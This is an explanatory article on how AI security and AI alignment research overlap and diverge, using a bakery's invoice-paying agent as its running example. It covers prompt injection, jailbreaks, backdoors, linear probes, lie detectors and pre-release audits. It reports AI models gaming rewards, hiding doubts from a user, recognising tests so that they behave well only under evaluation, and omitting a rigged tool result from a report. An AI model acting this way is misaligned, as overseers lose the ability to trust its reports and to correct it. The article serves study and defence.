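# Research methods shared by AI security and AI alignment, and where their needs diverge

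## What AI security and AI alignment each protect against

AI security and AI alignment are fields of research on preventing harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. AI security means protecting AI systems, their data and their safeguards from deliberate attack and misuse. AI alignment means making an AI system's own goals and conduct match what its developers and users intend, to prevent harm the system might cause with no hostile person involved. Researchers in both fields examine the inside of AI models, test them before release, monitor them in use, restrict what they can access and investigate failures, often with the same tools. A tool that meets the needs of one field can still fail to meet those of the other, because the two fields protect against different sources of harm.

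### One agent, three ways to fail

A bakery might hand its bookkeeping to an AI agent that reads suppliers' emails, compares invoices with orders and makes payments. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as an AI system that can use tools and act on its environment to pursue goals with little or no human oversight. The bakery's agent is built around a large language model, a neural network that developers have trained on a great deal of text. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and these stay fixed while the bakery uses the agent. When an email comes in, the network computes intermediate numbers called activations, which differ from one input to the next. Many models also produce a chain of thought, which is written reasoning that comes before the answer or the payment. Engineers can train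 a classifier, a program that sorts things into categories such as "ordinary" and "suspicious", on the email, the chain of thought or the activations.

Part of the model's training is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a person or program scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is only a proxy for what the developer wants, so where the two differ, training reinforces behaviour that scores well even if the developer doesn't want it.

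Suppose the agent pays an invoice that it should have refused. An outside attacker may have caused this by hiding instructions to the model in the invoice's text, which the agent then followed instead of the bakery's. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It can happen even if the developer trained the model well in every other respect. In a jailbreak, a related attack, the user writes prompts meant to get past the model's refusals.

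But the same payment could go out without an attacker. If the developer rewarded the model for closing invoices without complaints, the model may have learned to pay the doubtful ones, because payment closes them, and to leave the doubts out of its report to the baker. Researchers call this kind of unintended tendency misalignment. This form of it is called reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring. A standard example is a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and switches off its own camera.

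In a third possibility, which combines the other two, an attacker alters the model so that it becomes misaligned. Someone with access to the training data or the weights might build in a preference for one supplier, or a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. *AI Integrity* (2026) covers backdoors and secret loyalties, in which a model covertly serves the interests of a particular person or group. It also includes misaligned AI agents among the possible attackers. A model with goals its developers did not intend might tamper with its successor's training to pass those goals on. According to *AI Integrity*, current models probably lack this ability but may gain it in the near future.

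The baker loses money in all three cases, but the fixes have little in common. A better email filter will not fix a model that learned to pay doubtful invoices. Better scoring in the next round of training will not reveal who altered the previous round, or whether that person still has access.

### Alignment and the broader word "safety"

People often use "AI safety" to cover both security and alignment. The glossary of Bengio and colleagues defines a safe system as one that is unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or malfunction. It defines security much more narrowly, as resilience to technical interference such as cyberattacks or leaks of the model's source code. Alignment is a model's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, though the glossary doesn't specify whose. On these definitions, an agent can be well aligned with its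 user and still be unsafe, for example if it produces false tax records because the user wants them.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues from safety engineering that alignment is a requirement, a statement of what a system should do, and that a system can meet its requirements without being safe. For example, an agent that pays every approved invoice immediately, as intended, can empty the account the day before wages are due. Developers who equate alignment with safety can declare a system safe because it does what they intended.

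*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) separates three ideals that are all called alignment. Task reliability means that the system does what people want it to do. Social judiciousness means that it does not create or worsen harmful social trends where it is deployed. Takeover avoidance means that a highly capable system does not pursue undesirable outcomes in the world. The phrase "AI alignment" first appeared in research on this last concern, around 2016. These ideals can conflict. Reducing factual errors makes a model more reliable, but a researcher worried about takeover may object if the improvement comes without countermeasures, because it also makes a misaligned model more competent. Takeover avoidance matters most for a comparison with security, because a system with its own goals may have reason to work against the people checking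 it.

### How the distinction arose

Engineers distinguished accidents from attacks long before anyone did so for AI. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang et al., 2024) draws on that history, chiefly from aviation and nuclear power, and compares safety with security on four points: what each protects, its threat model, how it frames problems, and how institutions govern it.

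Safety work protects the surroundings from the system, while security work protects the system from malicious outsiders. Security covers the system's confidentiality (who can see the data), integrity (whether anyone has altered or subverted it) and availability (whether it runs when people need it). Qi and colleagues use this difference to explain a dispute over jailbreaks. Critics point out that the bomb-making advice from a jailbroken model tends to be naive and impractical, so the danger is small. A security researcher can grant that and still count the jailbreak as a failure, because it got past a guardrail that was supposed to stop it. Studying whether guardrails hold, even when the advice behind them is harmless, also prepares developers for models whose advice would be dangerous.

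A threat model describes who or what might cause harm, what they can do and what they know. Safety researchers have mostly assumed that nobody is trying to make the system fail, whereas security researchers assume that someone is. Training a model to refuse harmful requests can therefore succeed by the first standard and fail by the second, because it reduces harm in ordinary use but determined attackers get round it. The line between ordinary users and attackers is not always clear, since some of the people who provoke a chatbot into saying something vile are only curious or bored, as with Microsoft's Tay in 2016.

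The institutional split between safety and security has caused practical problems. A safety programme at the US National Science Foundation explicitly excluded research on defending learning systems against adversaries, while the defence research agency DARPA funded that research under a separate programme. In 2014 the US Food and Drug Administration had to issue guidance telling makers of medical devices to consider cybersecurity, although a risk management framework for safety was already in place. Chinese and Russian each have a single word for safety and security (*anquan* and *bezopasnost*). This complicated nuclear talks because the United States could often share safety techniques but was warier of sharing security techniques, which might expose weaknesses in its own systems. AI developers have similarly overlooked security. In the 2023 technical report on Meta's Llama 2 model, Qi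 and colleagues counted 299 uses of "safety" and five of "security", none of which referred to attacks on AI.

This framework places alignment under safety, as one of the qualities a system needs to be safe to use. That made sense for the alignment training of 2024, which mostly taught models to decline bad requests. It makes less sense once the worry is that a model behaves differently when nobody is checking, and the mathematics makes this easier to see.

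### Average loss and worst-case loss

Let d stand for the design of a system, safeguards included, let x be an input, and let L(d, x) be the loss that results when the system receives that input. Ordinary use supplies inputs according to some distribution D. Work against accidents then aims to

minimise, over d, the average E[L(d, x)], with x drawn from D.

The symbol E means the expected value, which is the average weighted by how often each input occurs. A terrible outcome on a very rare input adds little to it. Work against attackers has a different objective:

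minimise, over d, the maximum of L(d, a), taken over every attack a in A.

Here A is the set of attacks that the threat model puts within the attacker's means. The order of moves is important. The defender first chooses d. An adaptive attacker, who studies a defence and changes the attack to suit it, then looks for the attack in A that does the most damage against d, however unlikely that attack would be to occur by chance.

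The two can be far apart. Suppose the company that sells the bakery's agent tests it on 300,000 emails, drawn at random from ordinary business traffic, and finds no wrong payments. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^300,000, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/300,000, because ln(0.05) is about −3. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100,000. This is an example of the rule of three, which puts the upper limit at roughly 3/n after n trials without a failure. If a wrong payment costs £1,000, the expected loss is at most about a penny per email.

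A fraudster could find one email, absent from the 300,000, that reliably makes the agent pay. Sending it to 5,000 businesses that use the same agent and taking £1,000 from each would bring in £5 million. The company's figure implied a loss of no more than £50 from 5,000 ordinary emails. Its statistics were sound, but they measured how often a failing email turns up in ordinary traffic, and the fraudster picked this email because it makes the agent fail. Qi and colleagues make the same point about a fault that would occur by accident once in a million times but that an attacker could trigger every time.

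This is why security researchers often consider a defence discredited by a single successful attack, whereas a measure against accidents is worthwhile if it reduces their number. The two objectives can also conflict. Adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs built to make it fail, improves the worst case but can lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. By contrast, a hidden statistical mark in AI-written text helps readers identify such text when nobody is trying to remove the mark, but offers little protection against a knowledgeable person who rewrites the passage.

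### Why alignment fits neither formula

Alignment researchers also care about rare failures, so average behaviour is the wrong measure for them as well. In *Defining alignment research*, Ngo (2024) says they are mainly interested in worst-case misbehaviour, which may be very rare and arises mainly when a model expects to go undetected. Ngo compares this with cybersecurity, where systems are seldom secure unless a team makes security its main priority.

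A misaligned agent may fail on an ordinary email that no attacker has touched, so the maximum over attacks does not describe this problem either. The failure can also depend on whether the situation looks like a test, so it is not random in the way the rule of three requires. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use, an ability known as evaluation awareness.

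Suppose that 99% of the 300,000 test emails look artificial in some way, and that the model behaves properly whenever it detects this. Then only 3,000 of the tests show how it would behave at the bakery. The upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, and the figure of a penny per email rises to a pound. If the model recognises every test, passing them all puts no limit on its failure rate in real use. The company would usually not know which of these situations it was in. Many copies could also fail at once. All copies of a model share the same weights, so whatever makes one fail can make the others fail too.

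One response is to treat the model itself as the attacker and prepare for the worst it could do. This is a reasonable precaution, and some researchers build safeguards on this basis, but the analogy is imperfect. The agent already has the bakery's passwords, which an outside fraudster would have to steal. But its developer can read its activations, rerun it on the same email a thousand times and retrain it, which no security team can do to a fraudster. It is also unclear whether the model has any harmful tendencies. Preparing for the worst means assuming the model will do whatever harm it can, and a company that restricted its agents on that assumption might find them of little use. Alignment research tries to change what the model attempts, so it has to find out what the model tends to do as well as what it can do.

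A published reply to Ngo proposes replacing the contrast between average and worst case with one between "fragile" and "robust" methods. It argues that the distribution being averaged over is often unclear and that rare failures can have systematic causes. Fragile methods work as long as people can tolerate failures and fix the system after each one, while robust methods are necessary where even one failure is unacceptable. By this standard, the bakery can use fragile methods for small invoices, but a hospital that gives the same model authority over drug orders needs robust ones, whether the danger comes from a fraudster or from the model's training.

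### Where to draw the line

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes the two fields by intent. It defines AI safety, in which it includes alignment, as the property of avoiding unintended harmful outcomes, and AI security as resilience against intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations. The paper illustrates the difference with a message from Alice to Bob. To guard against noise on the line, Alice can attach a checksum, a short number calculated from the message, which Bob can recalculate to see whether anything changed. A checksum doesn't protect against Eve, an attacker who can alter the message and calculate a new checksum to match. For that, Alice needs an authentication code, which nobody can produce without a secret key.

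The analogy clearly separates noise from attack, and it also shows what a test of intent leaves out. A misaligned model is like an Alice who writes a false message to Bob herself. The checksum matches and the authentication code is valid because Alice holds the key. Poisoned training data raises a different difficulty. Lin and colleagues rightly count the poisoning as a security problem, but once the poisoned model is running, finding and removing the planted behaviour is much the same task as dealing with a tendency the model learned by itself.

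Lin and colleagues present the two as connected. An attacker who takes over a self-driving car can crash it, turning a security failure into a safety failure. Conversely, if training leaves a model too trusting, attackers can manipulate it more easily. Fixing one weakness may also create another.

*The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) instead distinguishes safety from security by who sets the standard, how much of the system it covers and when the work is finished. Singhal defines safety as reducing the risk from a whole system, including the people in it, to a level society tolerates. Security means keeping something within limits its owner has set, and against an adaptive attacker that work never finishes. Singhal concludes that the leading AI companies' "safety frameworks" are security documents, since each company writes its own limits and then checks whether its model stays within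 them. The criticism of companies setting their own standards is persuasive, but this definition of security also covers much of alignment work, because a model that deceives its developer has also crossed a limit the developer set.

Practitioners tend to use broad definitions too. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, include both protecting AI systems and defending against attackers who use AI, and they count AI agents that attack the infrastructure they run on as a threat to plan for. Several of them disclose that they work for companies selling the kinds of service they recommend. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, grouped alignment, interpretability (the study of models' inner workings) and cybersecurity into one field of "reliability and security" and asked researchers to rate 105 areas within it. Only 53 of the 515 people they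 invited took part, too few for a firm ranking. Still, eight areas came out as very important but too hard to advance much with $10 million over two years, and all eight involved either security engineering or understanding models in depth.

In the best-known change of label, the UK government announced on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. According to the press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, with a new team for criminal misuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, also said that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, in a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle acknowledged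 that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them.

Singhal cites the UK AI Security Institute's new name as an open shift from safety to security, but the institute also funds alignment research. According to its *Our priority research areas*, its Alignment Project funds work on two questions: how to prevent AI systems from carrying out actions that endanger collective security even when they attempt them, and how to design systems that do not attempt them in the first place. The second question is alignment under any of the definitions above. The institute puts the fund at over £27 million, with money from several governments, companies and philanthropic funders.

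### The case against a sharp split

The strongest argument against distinguishing AI security from AI alignment involves agents. According to *Agent-Native Immune System* (2026), the line between the two "collapses" for agents, because an attacker can turn an aligned agent into a weapon by corrupting its stored memory or taking control of its tools. This shows that alignment can't replace security, but not that the two are the same problem, since defenders could catch the attacker without changing the agent's training.

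A stronger argument is that security and alignment can share safeguards. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, several universities and other companies, proposes that engineers treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce the important rules outside it. The proposal is based on eleven real-world attacks, but a rule outside the model does not depend on why the model misbehaves. If the bakery's bank refuses any payment to a new account until the baker confirms it by telephone, it stops a bad payment whether the cause was a fraudster, bad training or a backdoor. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) similarly argues that whether a constraint counts as safety or security depends on the source of risk people have in mind, not on the constraint's wording.

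So it makes little sense to divide the rule itself sharply between security and alignment, but more sense to divide the evidence that the rule works. To trust the telephone check against fraudsters, the bank should hire people to attack it, let them study how it operates and see whether they can imitate the baker's voice. To trust it against a misaligned agent, the bank has to ask whether the agent, which writes the summary the baker reads before the call, could describe a bad invoice in a way that leads the baker to approve it.

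## Reading a model's internal state

The bakery's agent writes the summary that the baker reads before approving a payment, so the summary is poor evidence of whether the agent is misleading anyone. The agent's developer can also look for evidence in the model's activations, which are lists of thousands of numbers with no obvious meaning. The simplest tool for interpreting them is the linear probe, a small classifier trained on activations.

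### How a linear probe works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation, which is a vector. To build a probe for fraudulent emails, a developer collects emails people have labelled as fraudulent (y = 1) or ordinary (y = 0), runs the model on each one and saves the activations from a single layer, often near the middle. Averaging the activations over an email's tokens gives one vector h per email.

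The probe computes a score between 0 and 1:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The vector w holds one weight for each number in h. The product w·h multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results, b shifts the total up or down, and σ converts it into a score p. Training adjusts w and b in small steps to minimise the cross-entropy loss, and leaves the language model's own weights unchanged. The loss is −log p for a fraudulent email and −log(1 − p) for an ordinary one, added up over all the examples. Each example contributes a change to w proportional to (y − p)h. A fraudulent email with a low score therefore moves w towards its activation, an ordinary email with a high score moves w away from its activation, and an email that already has the right score has almost no effect.

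Suppose an activation vector h had only three numbers, and training produced w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −1. For an email with h = (1.5, −0.4, 0.6), w·h is 3.0 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 3.7. Adding b gives 2.7, and the score, σ(2.7), is about 0.94. For another email with h = (0.2, 0.9, 0.4), w·h is 0.4 − 0.9 + 0.2 = −0.3. Adding b gives −1.3, and the score is about 0.21.

The developer then uses labelled emails held out from training to choose a threshold, the score at which the system acts. Suppose a threshold of 0.5 catches 92 of 100 such frauds and wrongly flags 30 of 1,000 ordinary emails, a false positive rate of 3%. A threshold of 0.9 catches 80 frauds and flags two ordinary emails. If the company's customers receive 100,000 emails a day, ten of them fraudulent, the lower threshold causes about 3,000 false alarms a day and catches nine frauds. The higher one causes about 200 false alarms and catches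 eight frauds. Because frauds are so rare, most developers would choose the higher threshold.

Running the probe takes little extra compute, because the model computes h anyway and the probe adds only a few thousand multiplications per token to the model's billions. However, the probe's score shows only whether an activation lies on the "fraudulent" side of a dividing line, and that line may not match the distinction the developer intended. If most of the fraudulent emails in the training set contained spelling mistakes, the probe may detect spelling mistakes instead of fraud.

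### Sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders

A probe measures one property that its developer chose in advance. To find properties nobody thought to look for, researchers use tools that describe activations without labels.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild activations from a small number of parts. It first converts h into a much longer list of feature values, f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It then uses the features to compute an approximation of the original, ĥ = W₂f + b₂. In the standard form, training minimises

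‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·Σfᵢ.

The squared distance measures how far the approximation is from the original. The sum penalises active features, so most stay at zero for any given token. The constant λ sets the balance between the two. Researchers then read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and try to give it a name, such as "overdue invoices".

Naming features can be difficult, and the list of features can have gaps in unpredictable places. Judging the quality of a sparse autoencoder is also hard. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe how their team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between accurate reconstruction and few active features, without knowing how useful it was to reduce an error that remained substantial. They had predicted that probes built on these features would handle unfamiliar data better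 than ordinary probes, but the probes mostly did not.

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in ordinary text instead of as a list of features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one built at Anthropic from two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation h and writes a short description z. The other, the reconstructor, tries to reconstruct h from the description alone. Training minimises the average of ‖h − R(z)‖², where R(z) is the reconstructor's output. The verbaliser is trained by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to closer reconstructions.

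That objective does not require the description to be readable. Untrained copies produced nonsense, so the team first trained both on text summaries written by another Claude model. The team scored reconstructions by the share of variation in the activations they captured. A score of 0 means always guessing the average activation, and 1 means a perfect copy. The initial training reached 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8.

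The tool helped the team investigate why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model began its answer, and before anything in the prompt plausibly suggested it. This led the team to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated a foreign-language prompt into English but left the response in the original language. Researchers would probably not have thought to train a probe for this.

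The descriptions also contain invented details. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than specifics, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred across neighbouring tokens. They could establish this by checking the descriptions against the text. A claim about what the model was planning can't be checked this way, and the verbaliser, itself a capable language model, might add a plausible inference of its own. The verbaliser also writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so it is impractical to describe every token in a record longer than about 10,000 tokens.

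### Probes against misuse of Gemini

Google DeepMind uses probes to detect misuse of its Gemini models. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe how they developed the probes to flag prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Defenders and students ask similar questions. A student writing an exam answer, for example, may ask how a famous data breach happened. Cybersecurity experts therefore labelled both attack prompts and harmless prompts that resemble them.

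The team trained most of its probes on short prompts, because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. But Gemini users can submit up to about a million tokens, and the linear probe failed on prompts of that size. It averages scores over all tokens, so a short request barely changes the average for a long document. If a 100-token request scores +5 per token and the 900,000 tokens of ordinary code around it score −1 each, the average is −0.999, almost exactly what the code would score alone.

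Taking the highest-scoring tokens instead of the average solves this problem but makes false alarms likely, because among 900,000 harmless tokens, a few will probably score above a threshold that the team set on short prompts. As a compromise, the team chose a probe that calculates a weighted average within every run of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages. Kramár and colleagues report the following error rates, including, for comparison, those of Gemini 2.5 Flash itself when prompted to act as a classifier.

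| Detector | False positives, ordinary short prompts | Missed short attacks | False positives, long prompts | Missed long attacks | Missed attacks spread over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 1.1% | 13.7% | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% |
| Probe using highest-scoring tokens | 1.1% | 9.5% | 82.1% | 0.0% | 20.9% |
| Selected probe, highest ten-token average | 0.7% | 8.6% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% |
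| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 0.3% | 8.6% | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% |

The selected probe handles long prompts well, but it misses about a quarter of attacks that start innocently and become malicious over several turns of conversation. It also flags 11% of harmless conversations about security. Even a 0.7% false alarm rate on ordinary short prompts would mean 7,000 false alarms per million prompts.

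Gemini 2.5 Flash makes fewer errors on the team's weighted measure, which counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. But running it on every request costs more than 10,000 times as much as running a probe. The team therefore combined them by giving the probe two thresholds. A prompt that scores below the lower threshold goes through, one that scores above the upper threshold counts as an attack, and Flash classifies the uncertain prompts in between. The combination had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error overlap.

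This result is useful to a security team because a detector that needs little compute still reduces misuse even if it misses some attacks. Experts labelled the test prompts, so the team knows roughly how many attacks the detector misses.

### Probes for deception

Alignment researchers would like a similar detector for models that mislead the people they work for. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported an encouraging early result in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (February 2025). They trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model, partly by telling the model to make honest or dishonest statements about simple facts. They then tested the probes on more realistic situations, including one in which the model acts as a trader and conceals insider trading. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat, their probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. They still did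 not consider this a robust defence.

A high score can also come from a test that is too narrow. In an experiment in *Rift* (2026), a probe learned to distinguish lies from honest answers on 12 facts in one subject, such as geography, and then ranked every lie above every honest answer in two other subjects. But the small model had produced its lies from a template, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise the template.

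von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for this kind of error systematically. They asked three models nearly 1,500 yes-or-no questions, once as a helpful assistant and once while playing a character with false beliefs. A model playing a Ptolemaic astronomer, for example, denies that the Earth travels around the Sun. The team ran eight existing probes on the answers, including one from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, and many failed to flag the false ones.

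In that comparison, a probe could score well just by noticing which character the prompt described. The team removed this clue by placing the true and false answers after the same character prompt, and the probes did particularly badly there. To find out what the probes were tracking instead of truth, the team built three further tests:

- The prompt included examples that rewarded wrong answers, so that a false answer became more likely than a true one.
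- The prompt gave a character a false belief in private, without telling the model to express it.
- The correct answer broke a formatting instruction, while the wrong answer followed it.

Each of the eight probes failed at least one of these tests. Some were tracking how likely the answer was, or whether the model was following instructions. In most training data these correlate with honesty, so the probes had looked better than they were. The team then trained a new linear probe on elementary facts, adding examples in which the true answer conflicts with an instruction. This probe passed all three tests, but the team designed it with these particular confusions in mind, and there may be others.

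Some researchers doubt that a single probe can cover every kind of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) favours choosing probes to suit the type of deception, and tests this on ten datasets from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. *The Geometry of Lies* (November 2026) looks for separate directions in a model's activations for its knowledge and its adopted persona. Both approaches still need examples correctly labelled as lies.

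### Why lies are harder to label than attacks

The two uses differ most in these labels. An expert can read a prompt to judge whether it asks for help with a cyberattack. Experts make mistakes, and Kramár and colleagues suspect that wrong labels explain some of their detectors' errors, but a second expert can read the same prompt and correct the first.

Von Klinski and colleagues start from the definition that an AI lies if it states something it believes to be false. An expert can check whether the statement is false, but not what the model believed. Suppose the bakery's agent reports that a supplier confirmed a new account number by email, and no such email exists. The report would read the same whether the agent had misread another message or had represented, somewhere in its activations, that there was no confirmation and claimed one anyway.

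Fraser-Taliente and colleagues encountered a real case of this kind. Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model answered 491 and did not mention that the tool had returned a different number, although its instructions were to report results accurately. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave the answer. The team concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone. Other evidence that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool supports this reading, which is reasonable but still a judgement, and another researcher could label the same answer as deceptive.

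Researchers have several partial ways around the problem. One is to tell a model to lie, which makes the label certain. But a model that lies on instruction may differ internally from one that deceives unprompted, and tests by von Klinski and colleagues show how easily a probe can detect the instruction instead of the deception.

Von Klinski and colleagues instead define a "default belief" as what the model consistently says when it acts as a helpful assistant with no reason to lie. They asked each question five times in this setting and discarded it if the model's answers disagreed with the facts. This definition works well for a fact like the movement of the Earth. It can't work for something the model would conceal even in a neutral conversation, because whatever the model said instead would count as its default belief. Alignment researchers worry most about this kind of deception.

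Researchers can also change the circumstances and see whether a measurement responds. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied whether Opus 4.6 recognised safety tests without saying so. They could not observe this directly, so they made the test prompts more realistic, compared tests with real conversations, and altered the model's activations to strengthen or weaken its recognition of tests. Signs of test recognition in the tool's descriptions generally rose and fell as expected. This is good evidence that the tool detects something real, but it does not provide an error rate. The team warns that a reading of 20% doesn't mean the model assigns a 20% probability to being tested.

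Even detectors that need no labelled training data need labelled examples to test their accuracy. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used single neurons, the basic computing units of a network, to detect harmful text. They selected the neurons by what activates them and what they contribute to the output. The neurons generally outperformed keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap could make that comparison because people can label harmful text. A researcher testing a neuron that seems to respond to lying would need known lies to measure how often it was right.

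### Inputs that change and networks that change

A probe for misuse and a probe for deception also fail in different ways over time. The activation h depends on the input and the network's weights, and a user who attacks Gemini can choose only the input. Attackers who adapt their requests still get past the Gemini detectors, and Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of these attacks. But the defenders can collect the requests that got through, have experts label them and retrain the probe on the same network.

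Training changes a model's weights, so the same email can produce a different activation next month. A probe that worked before may then measure something else, even if the new training had nothing to do with deception. The developer can retrain the probe, but this requires examples of lies from the changed model, which brings back the labelling problem. The risk is greater if the probe's score is part of the training reward, because training then favours any change that lowers the score, including one that leaves the deception in place but represents it differently.

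Activations can also shift without any training. Von Klinski and colleagues cite research showing that a model's internal representation of truth can change a lot during one conversation. A developer who wants to use a deception probe on the bakery's agent therefore has to test the probe both at the start of long tasks and late in them, and test it again after every model update. A security team also has to repeat its tests, but mainly because attackers have found new inputs.

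### Practical uses or full understanding

Probes can be useful to people who understand very little of how a network works. Many interpretability researchers originally had the more ambitious goal of reverse-engineering whole networks, which means breaking them into parts and explaining how the parts work together to produce behaviour. Two of the best-known teams have since changed their priorities.

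In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that it had changed its approach. Nanda and colleagues argue that the field achieved its practical successes with a very incomplete understanding of models, and that near-complete reverse-engineering still seems far out of reach. They also believe researchers easily fool themselves about their progress, as they feel they themselves did with sparse autoencoders. They now recommend choosing a measurable task that stands in for the real goal. In their main example, from Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in existing tests because it had learned to recognise them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a vector associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The method was simple, and the result was immediately relevant to deciding whether to release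 the model.

Anthropic's interpretability team followed a year later, for reasons more to do with urgency. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that developers can learn less from what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that AI systems have caused incidents, including cyberattacks on real people and systems, and investigators need to know what led to them.

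Defenders of the older goal object to judging research by its foreseeable uses. In a comment on the DeepMind announcement, one critic said that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have been worse scientists if they had tried. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from small improvements, which can substantially reduce the risk from AI. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, an online critique, argues that when a team pursues both measurable results and understanding, the results tend to crowd out the understanding. It cites natural language autoencoders, which can invent the thoughts that researchers want to monitor.

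Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* challenges the claim that full understanding of a model is out of reach. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders largely because individual neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts, such as a neuron in an early image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped produce some of the original evidence, now thinks the field misread it. With ordinary improvements to that image model's architecture, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret, where almost none had been before. From preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons have one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative responses separately, and that only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A 2023 OpenAI project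 that Cammarata started had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. Shone and Dunlap lend it some support, as they also argue that neurons rarely combine unrelated concepts. If the hypothesis holds, reverse-engineering would take much less work, because researchers could study the network directly instead of an approximation of it. They would still need to know much more than what each neuron responds to before they could explain how a model arrived at a particular sentence.

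Alignment has more to gain than security from closing that gap. Google DeepMind can judge a misuse probe by its results on labelled prompts, whatever the probe detects inside the model. But to establish that the bakery's agent lied about the supplier's email, a researcher would have to show that the network represented the confirmation as missing and that this representation helped produce the false claim. Researchers could get that evidence if they successfully reverse-engineered the network, and could then use it to create the reliable labels that deception probes now lack.

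## Auditing a model before release

The company that makes the bakery's agent has to decide whether to sell it, even if nobody can read the agent's intentions from its activations. Large AI developers therefore audit a model before release, which means they systematically search it for dangerous or hidden behaviour. Auditors may use probes and autoencoders, but they mostly give the model tasks and study what it does.

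### What an audit has to establish

Auditors in both fields follow roughly the same procedure. They state what they are looking for, agree with the developer on what they may see and change, search, confirm that anything they find is real, and report it. Confirming a finding usually takes much more work in an alignment audit than in a security audit.

Suppose the company first orders a penetration test, in which security testers try to break into a system with its owner's permission. The testers check whether an outsider's email can make the agent pay an account that the baker never approved, using a copy of the agent connected to a dummy bank account. If an email works, they send it to a fresh copy to rule out a fluke, then write down the steps so the company's engineers can repeat them. The testers need only one confirmed break, because a fraudster who discovers the same email can send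 it to every customer.

An alignment auditor might look for a tendency to conceal doubts about invoices when nobody has tampered with anything. Suppose the agent hides a doubt in six of 2,000 test tasks. That is a rate of 0.3%, but the auditor wrote the tasks to provoke bad behaviour, so the rate among customers could be much lower. It could also be higher, if the auditor overlooked a common situation. The rate in ordinary use is

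r = q₁r₁ + q₂r₂ + … + qₙrₙ.

Each q is the share of ordinary work that falls into one type of situation, and the matching r is how often the agent misbehaves in that situation. An audit can estimate r for the situations it covers, but q must come from records of real use, which are scarce before release. If disputed invoices make up 0.2% of emails and the agent hides its doubts about 15% of them, they add 0.03% to the total, or 30 cases a day if the agent handles 100,000 emails daily. A bizarre prompt that makes the agent misbehave every time adds almost nothing to the total, because no ordinary customer would write it, but a security tester would still report it as a serious flaw.

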